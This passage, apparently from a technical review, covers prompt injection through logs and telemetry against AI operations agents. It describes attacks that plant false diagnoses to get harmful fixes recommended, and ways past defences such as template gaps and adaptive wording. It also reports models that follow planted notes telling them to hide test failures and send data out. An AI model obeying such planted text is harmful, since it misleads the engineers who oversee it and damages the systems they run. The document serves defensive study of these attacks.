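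Approving a fix in an outage is a different task. The engineer is under pressure to act rather than to close an alert, and usually has more than two options. A study of programmers is closer in that respect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty work. Participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but often missed faults that passed the checks, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only general checks that couldn't expose the problem, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

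The shop's older database would be a fault of the second kind. It would run normally after the change, and the errors would stop once the outsider stopped sending bad requests, so the fix would appear to the engineer to have worked.

### Evidence that people catch errors

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no knowledge of the subject or stake in it, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. On-call engineers know their systems and are affected by the result, so they may do better. But Microsoft's analysts were also professionals doing a familiar task, and the wrong all-clears still misled nearly half of them.

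Experience with the particular system seems to help reviewers catch errors. When Senja and colleagues scored ARGUS on ten test incidents, a practising on-call engineer lowered four scores where two other raters had agreed on full marks. One recommended command looked for a program in Amazon's software store, but the program came from a different one. The command looked correct to both raters, and only someone who thought about running it would notice the problem.

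All six engineers interviewed questioned the recommended fixes but trusted the diagnosis. "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it," one said. Trusting the diagnosis more than the fix is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, since ARGUS's diagnoses were right more often than its fixes. But it is a poor defence against a planted diagnosis, because a harmful fix looks sensible once the engineer has accepted the false cause.

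### How repeated attempts add up

FLASH with GPT-4.1, the most resistant combination in the trials by Pasquini and colleagues, adopted the attacker's fix 82% of the time. Suppose reviewers stop 90% of those fixes, a figure chosen only for illustration. If ten attempts are independent:

```
one attempt succeeds:           0.82 × 0.10 = 0.082, or about 8%
at least one of ten succeeds:   1 − (1 − 0.082)^10 = about 57%
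```

So a review that stops nine harmful fixes in ten still lets a patient attacker through more often than not. Real attempts affect one another, however, and the result depends heavily on how:

| What happens over ten attempts | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Each attempt is independent | 57% |
| Every attempt ends the same way as the first | 8% |
| The team recognises the attack the first time it stops a fix, and blocks it | 10% |
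| Reviewers tire, and stop only 70% of harmful fixes after the fifth attempt | 84% |

The second row could apply if the same engineer sees the same message every time and reacts the same way. In the third row, the outcome depends on whether the reviewer approves the first harmful fix they see, which happens 10% of the time. An engineer who rejects a fix only because it seems unwise leaves the attacker free to try again, so finding the source of the bad advice is much more useful than rejecting it.

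*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness, because people who see many prompts start approving them without looking. It also cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause this fatigue.

Engineers may also stop fewer than 90% of harmful fixes. If they stopped only 54%, the rate at which Microsoft's analysts caught wrong all-clears, one attempt would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 76% of the time.

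### Better review screens

One improvement is to link each claim to the original log line, so that the engineer can open it with one click. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the whole task alone, and other research in which explanations increased it.

A clearer screen doesn't guarantee better decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people who checked the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first, the agent's log claimed that it had put three items in a shopping basket. The participant read the log and believed it, although the basket held two. For the last study, the researchers designed a screen that listed the requirements of the task and the agent's assumptions. Compared with the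 existing screen, its effects in standard deviations were:

- Participants found errors faster, by 0.65.
- Their accuracy rose by 0.18, which the researchers did not consider meaningful.
- When they missed an error, their confidence that the agent was right rose by 0.85.

The study had few participants, so its effect sizes are uncertain. But participants who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process, and a tidy list of steps can encourage that mistake. Links should therefore lead to the original records rather than the agent's account of them.

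The form of an explanation can matter as well. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to sort simulated alerts with AI advice:

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 s |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 s |
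| Confidence bar, with reasoning on request | 82% | 19.1 s |

The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Novices tended to place too much trust in the written reasoning, the form of explanation closest to a chat summary. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, did not include a group without AI, so we can't tell from the figures whether any of the explanations is better than no advice.

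Of the methods that have been tested, explaining what would change the verdict is also the closest to showing a competing diagnosis. The shop's message could add that one visitor might be causing the errors, and that counting requests by sender would confirm or rule this out. An agent that has accepted a planted cause may not suggest an alternative, so the team might do better to attach a fixed list of alternatives to each type of alarm.

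Marking text that came from a visitor would help the engineer see that the stated cause began as a discount code. ARGUS already labels each piece of evidence by its source, but labelling evidence as log data doesn't show whether the company or a visitor wrote the text in it. No controlled study seems to have tested whether marking visitors' text changes reviewers' decisions.

General warnings are less promising. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways to make people more careful with a language model's advice: a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that left out the final answer. All three reduced over-reliance but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. An engineer could do this by writing down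 a suspected cause before opening the agent's message, although this would lose some of the time the agent saves.

### Second reviewers and test errors

If two reviewers each stop 90% of harmful fixes and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds would then fall from 57% to about 8%. This works only if the second reviewer examines the records instead of reading the same summary.

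People find it hard to stay independent of an assistant they work with. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working SOC, doesn't treat the analysts as independent judges of the assistant's accuracy, because the assistant's reasoning had influenced them. A second AI may not solve this. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written code reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found additional minor faults but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

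*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, and withholding approval rights from anyone who benefits when the work goes through. It reports no measured effects for either proposal, but a team that planted false diagnoses in drills would have its own figure to use in place of the 90% assumed above. The drills should prevent the recommended fix from reaching the live system if a reviewer approves it.

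### Losing the skill to disagree

Reviewers can only challenge a diagnosis if they know how to make one. Palcuie asks what an engineer learns when Claude finds the fault and the engineer just approves its suggestion to undo a change, which works. He worries that junior engineers won't get to train on easy incidents and will then face a hard one that the model can't solve. Senior engineers may also lose practice, and with fewer night-time calls they may lose some of their motivation to fix the underlying problem. He calls the question unresolved and offers no measurements.

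The engineers who gain most from an agent may also be the least able to check it. Engineers interviewed about ARGUS estimated that it saved 20 to 30 minutes on an unfamiliar messaging system but only two to five on routine problems. With its help, an engineer three months into the job could work out the next step on a system that was new to them. But a newcomer has little to compare the diagnosis with if it is wrong.

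*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. An operations team could do this without slowing a real recovery by replaying records of past incidents and having engineers diagnose some of them before seeing the agent's answer.

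## Cleaning and labelling log content before the model reads it

A company can try to keep planted text away from the model, rather than rely on an engineer to reject a planted diagnosis. The most effective published method, AIOpsShield, replaces whatever a visitor typed with a neutral label. It stopped every attack that Pasquini and colleagues repeated, but they used the same tool to find the fields to protect and to deliver the attacks. Other defences, which leave the text in place and try to detect it, mark it or restrict the model's answer, have done much worse.

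### What signed logs protect

Many organisations protect their logs against tampering by storing a check value with each line. One common design computes it from the line and the previous check value:

```
check value = H( previous check value + this line )
```

*H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text changes. If an intruder edits or deletes a line, the later check values no longer match. The intruder could recompute them all, so the system regularly signs the latest value with a key that the intruder can't reach.

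This would expose someone who rewrote stored warnings, as Huang and colleagues did in their tests, if the software checks each line before parsing it. It would miss the attacker in Herath and colleagues' study, who changes event numbers after the parser produces them.

Signing log entries doesn't stop telemetry injection, because the attacker doesn't tamper with the log. If a visitor types a false diagnosis into the online shop's discount box, the checkout program writes and signs an accurate copy of it. The signature proves that the shop's software wrote the line, but the visitor wrote the text quoted in it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) makes the same point about cloud providers, which record file names and browser identifiers exactly as the sender supplied them.

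Comparing different records has a similar limit. Bilal and colleagues propose measuring how far logs, metrics and traces disagree, and distrusting them when the disagreement exceeds a threshold set on clean data, but they warn that sources can agree and still be wrong. *HunterAgent* (2026) describes a system for reconstructing intrusions and tests it against an attacker who knows how it works and forges network records. The forgeries amounted to 5% of a day's records and cut the system's precision by 8.7 percentage points, although checks against other records prevented a larger drop.

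Telemetry injection would probably pass such a check, because only the explanation for the visitor's failed requests is false. The requests did fail, so the logs, the error count and the traces all show failures at 14:20.

### How AIOpsShield replaces a visitor's text

AIOpsShield depends on three assumptions about telemetry: a program can produce only a limited range of messages, which its operators can discover in advance; most messages have a regular structure, so software can separate their parts; and an agent seldom needs a visitor's exact words to find a fault.

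The setup takes place before the agent goes live:

1. The company runs AIOpsDoom on its own application, with a harmless marker (a unique string) in place of the false diagnosis. Its engineers add any kinds of request that the tool's crawler misses.
2. The software collects all the logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker, including versions with different capitals or in a common encoding called base64.
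3. It derives a template for each record that contains the marker, names the variable parts, and flags the part with the marker as untrusted.

If a record has a strict format such as JSON, a program can derive the template, and a language model only names the parts. For looser text, the model writes a regular expression, a pattern that software can match against a line. Real input may contain characters that the marker standing in for it doesn't, so the software makes five copies of the line, each with a different random string in place of the marker, and the model has to write one expression that matches all five. If the expression fails, the software returns an error message and the model tries again. No outsider's text is present at this stage, so an attacker can't mislead the model that writes the templates.

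Once the agent is running, the software compares each record with the templates before the agent receives it. Here is how it would treat one line from the shop:

```
MARKER SENT   09:15:40 ERROR checkout: unknown discount code
              "MARKER-7Q" client=198.51.100.4

TEMPLATE      <time> ERROR checkout: unknown discount code
              "<discount_code>" client=<address>
UNTRUSTED     discount_code

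LIVE RECORD   14:20:11 ERROR checkout: unknown discount code
              "[false diagnosis and fix]" client=203.0.113.7

AGENT READS   14:20:11 ERROR checkout: unknown discount code
              "discount_code#12" client=203.0.113.7
```

The same text gets the same label in every record and incident. If the visitor sends it 212 times, the agent reads `discount_code#12` 212 times beside the same address, which points to the correct diagnosis, that one visitor is sending bad requests. AIOpsDoom varies its text slightly, so a real attack would produce several labels. The log store keeps the original record for engineers to read.

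### Results of the repeated attacks

Setup produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place. None succeeded, whereas 90% had before, because AIOpsShield replaced all the planted text before it reached an agent.

This is good evidence that the replacement works, but weak evidence that setup finds every field that needs protection. The same fuzzer located the fields and later delivered the attacks, so any field it missed during setup would probably have gone untested too. A harder test would have a different tool, or a person, look for unprotected fields. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) only repeats the original finding that the defence blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance. No independent replication seems to exist.

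To measure how AIOpsShield affects ordinary diagnosis, the researchers gave the FLASH agent, running on GPT-4.1, 12 tasks from AIOpsLab with no attacker. The agent tried each task three times without AIOpsShield and three times with it, succeeding in 18 of 36 runs without it and 17 of 36 with it. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The test was not very demanding, however. The agent failed every run of five tasks even without AIOpsShield, so those tasks could not have shown any loss. The 12 tasks also covered only two kinds of fault, a service set to the wrong network port and a missing database user, neither of which has anything to do with what a visitor typed.

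### Faults caused by a visitor's input

The assumption that agents rarely need visitors' text is weakest when the text itself causes the fault. No published test seems to cover this, but the shop example shows what an agent would lose:

| Fault | What the agent sees after cleaning | What it can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody deleted the discount database's index | Lookups fail for every label | The cause, as before |
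| One code contains a character that makes the lookup hang | Every failure has the same label | Which code fails, but not why |
| Every code containing a space fails | Failures under many labels | Little, because the labels hide what the codes have in common |
| Checkout breaks in one version of a browser | Failures under several browser labels | Little, because the version number is gone |

The labels show whether two values are identical, but not whether they are similar. Faults like the last two are common on websites, so a company that adopts AIOpsShield should expect its agent to do worse on them.

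The company could recover some of this information by having its own software describe the text without quoting it, for example as `length=9, spaces=1`. An outsider can influence those numbers but can't use them to write a sentence. This kind of cleaning would keep the image count that led Claude to the New Year's Eve fraud at Anthropic. The agent could also ask an engineer to open the original record.

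Cleaning works poorly for security teams, because an attacker's exact text is often the evidence. If a search containing database commands becomes `search_term#40`, a model can't distinguish an attempted break-in from an ordinary search. Manivannan and Alharthi want such text kept visible in the final report, because suppressing evidence "is its own failure". Cleaning would also leave very little of a Sentry error report, because an outsider can write almost all of it.

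### How text can get past the templates

AIOpsShield changes a record only if the record matches a template. Anything else reaches the agent as it is, so a gap in the setup becomes a gap in the protection. There are several ways this could happen:

- The setup may never trigger a message. Some errors appear only after a real payment or during an outage, and the crawler may cause neither.
- A program may alter the marker. If it shortens or translates text before logging it, the search may not recognise what is left.
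- A new release may change a message. If a developer rewords "unknown discount code" as "discount code not found", the old template stops matching, and the agent starts reading what visitors type.
- A message may have no regular structure. Pasquini and colleagues found no such messages in their three applications but acknowledge that other software may produce them.

Software updates are probably the biggest practical problem, because they often change log messages. A company would need to repeat the setup for each release, preferably as part of the automated tests it already runs. It could also withhold every record that matches no template, but the agent would then miss the newest messages just after a release, when faults are more likely.

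Pasquini and colleagues argue that the defending company has the advantage because it can read its source code, while an outsider has to guess which fields it logs. That advantage disappears with open-source software, which both sides can read, and with purchased products whose code neither side can see. The researchers also say they can't guarantee that the templates will work for every possible input, and recommend checking them by hand.

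Even perfect templates would remove only the text an outsider writes into the logs. The outsider could still set off an alarm, or stage recoveries that make a restart look like an effective fix. A false runbook or a malicious tool would also bypass AIOpsShield, which cleans only telemetry.

### Detectors that look for planted instructions

Companies can buy or download detectors that flag prompt injection, which would be simpler than building templates. Pasquini and colleagues tested three, running them separately on each line the agent received. PromptShields is a commercial service from Microsoft, and Prompt-Guard 2 is an open model from Meta. DataSentinel is a research method that trains a language model against simulated attackers who adapt to it.

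PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of the false diagnoses, and DataSentinel flagged 15%. None of the three flagged a harmless line.

Shah got similar results with the 32 harmful texts that he placed in cloud records:

| Detector | Texts flagged |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Prompt Shield | 1 of 32 |
| Google's Model Armor | 0 of 32 |
| Protect AI's open-source classifier | 1 of 32, plus one false alarm |

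A fourth product, from Amazon, did not inspect what an agent's tools return, so it never checked the records. Shah reports that the detectors did flag the same texts when he removed the log formatting. He concludes that timestamps, service names and error codes make a planted command look like ordinary repair advice.

It might therefore help to extract the untrusted field and give the detector only that. But a false diagnosis looks less like an attack than Shah's commands do, and nobody seems to have tested detectors on false diagnoses by themselves.

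A weak detector could still be useful as an alarm. In one example run, AIOpsDoom planted 29 records. If DataSentinel had an independent 15% chance of flagging each one, it would flag at least one about 99% of the time, and an engineer could then look for the rest. The real chance is probably lower, because the records contain nearly the same text, so the detector may miss them all for the same reason.

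### Marked fields, keyword filters and fixed outputs

*Poisoning the Watchtower* tested three simple defences on its security-log assistant, which ran on gpt-4o-mini:

- Marked fields put a labelled tag around each value and tell the model that the values are untrusted data.
- Keyword filtering adds a program that replaces suspicious phrases with the word "FILTERED".
- Fixed outputs also use marked fields, but restrict the answer to a set form, such as one of three labels or one of three prepared sentences.

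Averaged over every task and kind of planted text, successful injections fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with marked fields, 13.2% with keyword filtering and 11.8% with fixed outputs. These averages include direct commands and disguised text, which rarely worked even without a defence. The two kinds of text that did work give a less encouraging picture:

| Planted text and task | No defence | Marked fields | Keyword filter | Fixed outputs |
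|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, classification | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority, recommendation | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Imitation of log structure, classification | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Imitation of log structure, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Imitation of log structure, recommendation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
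| Average of these six | 51% | 33% | 23% | 24% |

On these six, fixed outputs did no better than keyword filtering. An attacker who knows which texts work should expect to succeed about a quarter of the time against either defence. Nobody tested the two defences together.

Fixed outputs limit how the model can answer, but it has already read the planted text by then. If a fake note from a senior analyst leads it to treat a break-in as an approved test, it can still pick "benign" from the list. For classification, false claims of authority succeeded more than twice as often with fixed outputs as with marked fields alone. The researchers suggest that restricting the choice pushes more doubtful cases towards "benign", but this explanation is uncertain because they describe a choice between two labels, while their method lists three.

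Restricting the model to fixed outputs, such as the label "suspicious", prevents it from copying an attacker's words into its answer. That would matter where a second agent reads the first one's conclusions, as Cursor read Seer's in the Sentry demonstration. Even a wrong label couldn't contain a command for the second agent to run.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* also proposes making the model cite the log fields that support any verdict that an event is harmless. A program could then reject a verdict that rests on, for example, a browser identifier, because the visitor supplies that text. The researchers did not test this rule, and it would fail if the model cited a trusted field while relying on an untrusted one.

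### Separating fields by who wrote them

Manivannan and Alharthi apply a similar idea to cloud investigations. They set up a decoy, an Amazon storage folder full of fake files that no legitimate program has any reason to open. When someone opens it, an agent investigates and writes a report. The design divides each event record into two groups of fields:

| Source | Fields |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Time, network address, access key, account identity, folder, action, error code |
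| Client | File name, browser or program identifier |

The prototype uses this division only to group events into sessions by address, access key, identity and folder, so an intruder can't merge or split sessions by choosing a particular file name. An intruder can still split a session by waiting, because the prototype closes a session after 15 minutes without activity. In one of the ten tests, a 20-minute pause made it report a single intrusion as two incidents.

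Manivannan and Alharthi also specify protections that the prototype does not implement:

- Software would shorten the client's text and neutralise special characters before the model reads it.
- Programs that compare events would use only a coded form of the text, which shows whether two values match without revealing their words.
- The model would receive the text in a marked region, with an instruction to treat it as data.
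- The final report would display the text in a form that can't alter the report's layout.

The second protection resembles AIOpsShield's consistent labels and is probably the strongest, because wording has no effect on a program that only compares codes. The third closely resembles the marked fields in the security-log tests. Even with the fields marked, about a third of the more effective injections still worked.

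The prototype fully reconstructed nine of the ten test incidents, and Manivannan and Alharthi could trace every claim in its reports to a record. They scored the reports themselves. None of the incidents included planted instructions. Tracing claims to records also would not expose a planted falsehood, because a report that repeats a false explanation an intruder wrote in a file name still matches the record. The researchers call for tests of whether the model acts on planted text or makes unintended tool calls, and they consider the missing protections essential before anyone uses the system in production.

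*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) requires records that agents will read to keep outside text separate. It also requires evidence of where each record came from and which parts of the system were being monitored, so that an agent can tell whether an absence of records means that the system is healthy or that monitoring failed. If programs separated visitors' text when they first wrote a record, nobody would have to use templates to separate it later, and rewording a message would not break the separation. However, developers would have to change their logging code, which a company can't do for software it buys.

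### Defences against attackers who adapt

Most tests of prompt-injection defences use a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence and change the wording until something works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against automated attacks and human attackers that adapted in this way. Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. The adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% against most of them. The results for five kinds of defence relevant to logs were:

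| Defence | How it works | Successful adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| PromptGuard, Model Armor and Protect AI | Detect suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a test task | Bypassed in every case |

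A fixed set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two, so the results depended heavily on which attacks were used. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) also describes an adaptive attack that defeated DataSentinel every time.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a log agent. The tests covered other kinds of task, and the automated attack on the detectors received the detectors' confidence scores after each attempt, whereas someone who plants text in a company's logs normally sees no response. But they can practise on their own copy of a commercial agent, as Tenet did in its lab test.

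*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a language model that removes planted instructions before the main model reads the text. Adaptive attacks, which people wrote by hand specifically to fool the filter, succeeded less than 1% of the time. Hand-written attacks are a fairly easy test, though, and a filter that looks for instructions might miss a false diagnosis because it reads like a statement of fact.

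*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine combinations of defences against an attacking agent that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that worked was ordinary program code that checked the model's answers, which let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. But the attacker was trying to extract secrets, and a program can search an answer for a known secret. A harmful fix is harder to recognise because it can take many forms, some of which are right in other circumstances.

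*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that the defences most likely to last depend on something an attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. AIOpsShield fits that description because, once it is running, it replaces text based on the field it appears in. Writing a more persuasive diagnosis doesn't help the attacker, who would have to find a field or message that the templates miss.

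No published test seems to have given an adaptive attacker that task. A company can look for such gaps itself by regularly sending new markers through its live system and raising an alarm if one appears in the agent's input.

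## Limiting what a recommendation can change

No filter is certain to block every planted diagnosis, so a company also needs to limit the harm an agent can do if one gets through. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because language models don't inherently separate data from instructions. According to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026), the agency said defenders can at best reduce its likelihood or its impact. A company can reduce the likelihood by cleaning log content, and the impact by having separate software check every change before it reaches the live system.

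### The confused deputy

In a confused-deputy attack, an outsider gets a program to misuse its legitimate access. The program is called a deputy because it acts on authority that somebody else gave it. At the online shop, a visitor can type discount codes but can't replace the database. If the agent can replace it, and the visitor types text that causes the agent to do so, the visitor has used the agent's permission. The agent in the Cloudflare demonstration of Ghostjacking was also a confused deputy.

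*KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for company agents, points out that an agent with production credentials can decide for itself which changes reach the live system. Ordinary access controls don't stop this, because they check whose account is making the change, and the agent is using its own.

### Separating the proposal from the change

Bilal and colleagues recommend separating proposing from committing. The model reads the records and drafts a change, but it can't apply the change. Separate software, which they call a gate, decides whether to allow it. The model must have no control over the gate and no way around it. In slightly simplified notation, their rule is:

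```
apply change a only if   P(a)   and   C(x with a applied)   and   G(E)
```

*P* checks whether the company's rules permit the change. *C* works out what the system's present state, *x*, would become after the change and tests whether the result still meets certain conditions. *G* checks where the agent's evidence, *E*, came from and whether the sources agree.

*P* and *C* don't depend on the agent's diagnosis, so an attacker can't influence them by writing a more persuasive one. *G* is weaker protection against telemetry injection because the visitor's failed requests are real and the records of them agree. Bilal and colleagues also caution that a gate can enforce only the conditions somebody has written down, and that it may rely on outdated information about the system.

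Things can also go wrong between approval and execution. Suppose the gate approves two extra servers, but the cloud provider's reply gets lost. The agent can't tell whether the request worked, so it tries again, and the shop may end up with four extra servers. *KedgeFlow* handles this by attaching each approval to a single-use allowance. A replacement approval draws on the same allowance, so it can't authorise the change a second time.

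### The checks in order

An agent should start with read-only access. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends this as the default, with stronger controls on any tool that can make changes. It gives the example of Stratus, which leaves diagnosis to read-only agents and repairs to a separate agent that can undo its changes. A read-only agent can still recommend a harmful fix. An engineer who copies the recommended command into their own terminal bypasses every later check, so engineers' changes need to go through those checks too.

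An agent that makes changes needs narrow credentials. A credential might cover one service and one kind of change, and expire after an hour. Bilal and colleagues advise against giving agents a general command shell by default. They prefer tools with restricted inputs, such as a restart tool that accepts only the name of a service.

The gate then compares the proposed action with a list of permitted ones and refuses anything else. In *KAIJU* (2026), a design for controlling what agents execute, the model isn't shown any tool missing from its list. Each tool also has a fixed impact level: 0 for reading, 1 for changing something and 2 for deleting it. The highest level allowed depends on what started the task, and the model can't raise it. A routine scheduled task gets level 0, and a task from a human operator gets level 1. Because outsiders can set off alarms, a task started by an alarm should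 probably get level 0 too.

A list of permitted commands can backfire if the software checks only their names. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let an attacker change what some permitted commands did. Cursor still approved those commands automatically because they were on the list.

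Next, the gate tests conditions that must stay true, which engineers call invariants. Network engineers have done this for years. Bilal and colleagues cite Batfish, which predicts how traffic would flow under a proposed configuration, and VeriFlow, which blocks unsafe rules before they reach network devices. For online services, they suggest four conditions:

- Response times stay within a limit.
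- Failures stay within the amount the team has agreed to tolerate.
- The change affects no more than a set number of users.
- Critical services can still reach one another.

All four concern reliability, so a change that weakens security can still meet them all. A company therefore has to add its own security conditions.

A person then approves any change that could affect many users or would be hard to undo. For network changes, Bilal and colleagues suggest a risk score:

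```
risk = α × reach + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)
```

The company chooses the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*, and the score above which the agent can't proceed alone. The reviewer should see the exact change, the results of the checks, the plan for trying it out, the conditions for reversing it, and links to the evidence. Since reviewers miss some harmful fixes, their approval should not override a failed check.

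Meta's "Rule of Two" is a simpler test of when an agent needs human approval. As Help Net Security describes it, an agent working without approval may have at most two of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that reads a company's logs usually has the first two, so it would need approval before sending anything outside the company.

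After a change is approved, the company applies it to a few servers, watches them for a while, and then extends it to the rest. The required conditions must hold at every stage, because a change that is safe once complete can still cause an outage partway through.

The last check is automatic reversal. If errors rise above a set level, software restores the previous state without waiting for the agent. This can't recover deleted data, so deletions need approval beforehand. An outsider who can cause errors might trigger the reversal of a good change, such as a security update. The team can reduce that risk by comparing the changed servers with unchanged ones, since the outsider's bad requests should cause errors on both.

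### Three harmful fixes

Pasquini and colleagues tried to make agents recommend an untrusted package source, an older program with known security holes, or a weaker setting such as unencrypted health checks. Suppose the shop's agent can apply changes that pass the gate. The checks would then work like this:

| Check | New package source | Vulnerable older version | Unencrypted health checks |
|---|---|---|---|
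| Read-only access | No longer applies | No longer applies | No longer applies |
| Narrow credentials | Stop it if the agent can't change package settings | Allow it if the agent can change versions | Allow it if the agent can edit health checks |
| Permitted actions | Stop it, because this action isn't listed | Allow it if any version is acceptable | Allow it if any health-check setting is acceptable |
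| Required conditions | Stop it if packages must come from approved sources | Stop it if versions with known holes are forbidden | Stop it if health checks must be encrypted |
| Human approval | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Gradual rollout | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Automatic reversal | Not triggered | Not triggered | Not triggered |

Adding a package source is the easiest change to block. An agent repairing an outage seldom needs a new source of software, so the company can leave that change off the list of allowed actions. If a team does need one, an engineer can add it through the normal review process.

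Health checks need a rule about the configuration that results from a change. The agent may have a good reason to edit health-check settings, because a timeout that is too short can make a healthy server look broken. The gate should therefore allow changes to the timeout but block any configuration that turns off encryption. This rule should be easy to maintain because it has few legitimate exceptions.

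Gradual rollout and automatic reversal probably wouldn't stop any of the three, because they test whether the service works, and it could still work normally afterwards. Both checks are still valuable against mistaken fixes that break something.

### Why downgrades are hardest to stop

Undoing a recent release is a normal repair and often the fastest one, so a company can't simply forbid it. A downgrade may also get a low risk score, because the team has gone back to earlier versions before and the older version has already passed its tests.

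A safer rollback tool would let the agent undo only the latest release, without naming a version to restore. The tool would then restore the previous approved version. If the shop runs version 8.2 of its discount database, this might take it back to 8.1 but never to 5.1. Before restoring it, the gate would check a current list of known security holes, because a version that was safe at release may not be safe now.

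A rule that blocks only lower version numbers is not enough, since one of the planted "downgrades" in those trials had a higher number.

One case remains difficult even with good rules. Suppose version 8.2 fixed a security hole in 8.1 but also broke checkout. Restoring 8.1 would end the outage and reopen the hole. The gate should block an automatic rollback, and a person has to decide whether to accept the outage or restore 8.1 with temporary protection. The list of known holes also can't include those that nobody has reported yet.

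### What the checks cost

The checks sometimes block good repairs. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) found that controls outside the model cut successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7% but wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. If a repair took three changes, each with an independent 11.1% chance of being wrongly refused, at least one would be refused about 30% of the time.

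Trying each change on a few servers first slows recovery. At Krafton, where repairs take 10.3 minutes on average, a ten-minute trial before extending each change would nearly double that time. A company can use shorter trials for changes that are easy to undo, but a short trial may miss a fault that develops slowly.

Someone also has to maintain the rules. A new service needs its own permitted actions, and an outdated list of approved versions could block an urgent security update. Engineers will sometimes need to bypass the rules in an emergency. Bilal and colleagues recommend recording bypasses separately from ordinary approvals, which would show the team which rules people bypass most often.

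A gate that sends too many changes to a person causes approval fatigue. Bilal and colleagues advise against repeated requests that give the reviewer little information. The gate should approve or refuse routine changes automatically and refer a change to a person only when the decision requires judgement.

Even a permitted action can do harm. Restarting the shop's database interrupts customers' payments, and an outsider who can cause errors may be able to trigger repeated restarts. The gate could allow, say, two restarts an hour and then call an engineer. Similar limits could apply to adding servers, which costs money.

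A gate also can't help when an agent wrongly does nothing, because it checks only the changes the agent proposes. If planted text leads the agent to treat an alarm as harmless, the gate has nothing to block. The company needs an alarm that reaches a person without going through the agent, such as one that goes off when errors have continued for 15 minutes.

### Misled models and completed changes

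Measuring only how often a model is misled can't show whether limits outside the model work. Pasquini and colleagues counted harmful recommendations, and Shah counted attempted commands. A model could do badly on both measures and still cause little harm if a company's controls blocked the changes.

*Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (Mikhalev, 2026) reports how often models acted on planted text and whether they got past the limits. Mikhalev, an infrastructure engineer, set up Cypress, a tool that tests websites automatically, to run three tests on a small page of orders. The test that checked whether the page shortened long delivery notes failed, and Cypress included a customer's full 407-character note in the error message.

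The note contained instructions for the AI agent that summarises failed tests, including instructions to leave the failure out of its summary and send data to an outside address. Mikhalev ran the tests 55 times between 8 and 29 November 2026, and each of three open models assessed the failures 165 times. One model acted on the note in 156 of its assessments (95%), and the others did so in 12 (7%) and 9 (5%).

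Mikhalev reports that the limits stopped every attempt. The agent held no credentials for Cypress, the team's chat system or the servers. It read the test results through a restricted channel and could post only once, through separate software.

This is a useful demonstration of the principle, but one person built and tested the system, and nobody uses it in production. The 165 assessments give a good idea of how often that particular note misled each model. They are a much weaker test of the limits, because software that blocks an action once will normally block it every time. In a harder test, somebody else would look for a way around the limits.

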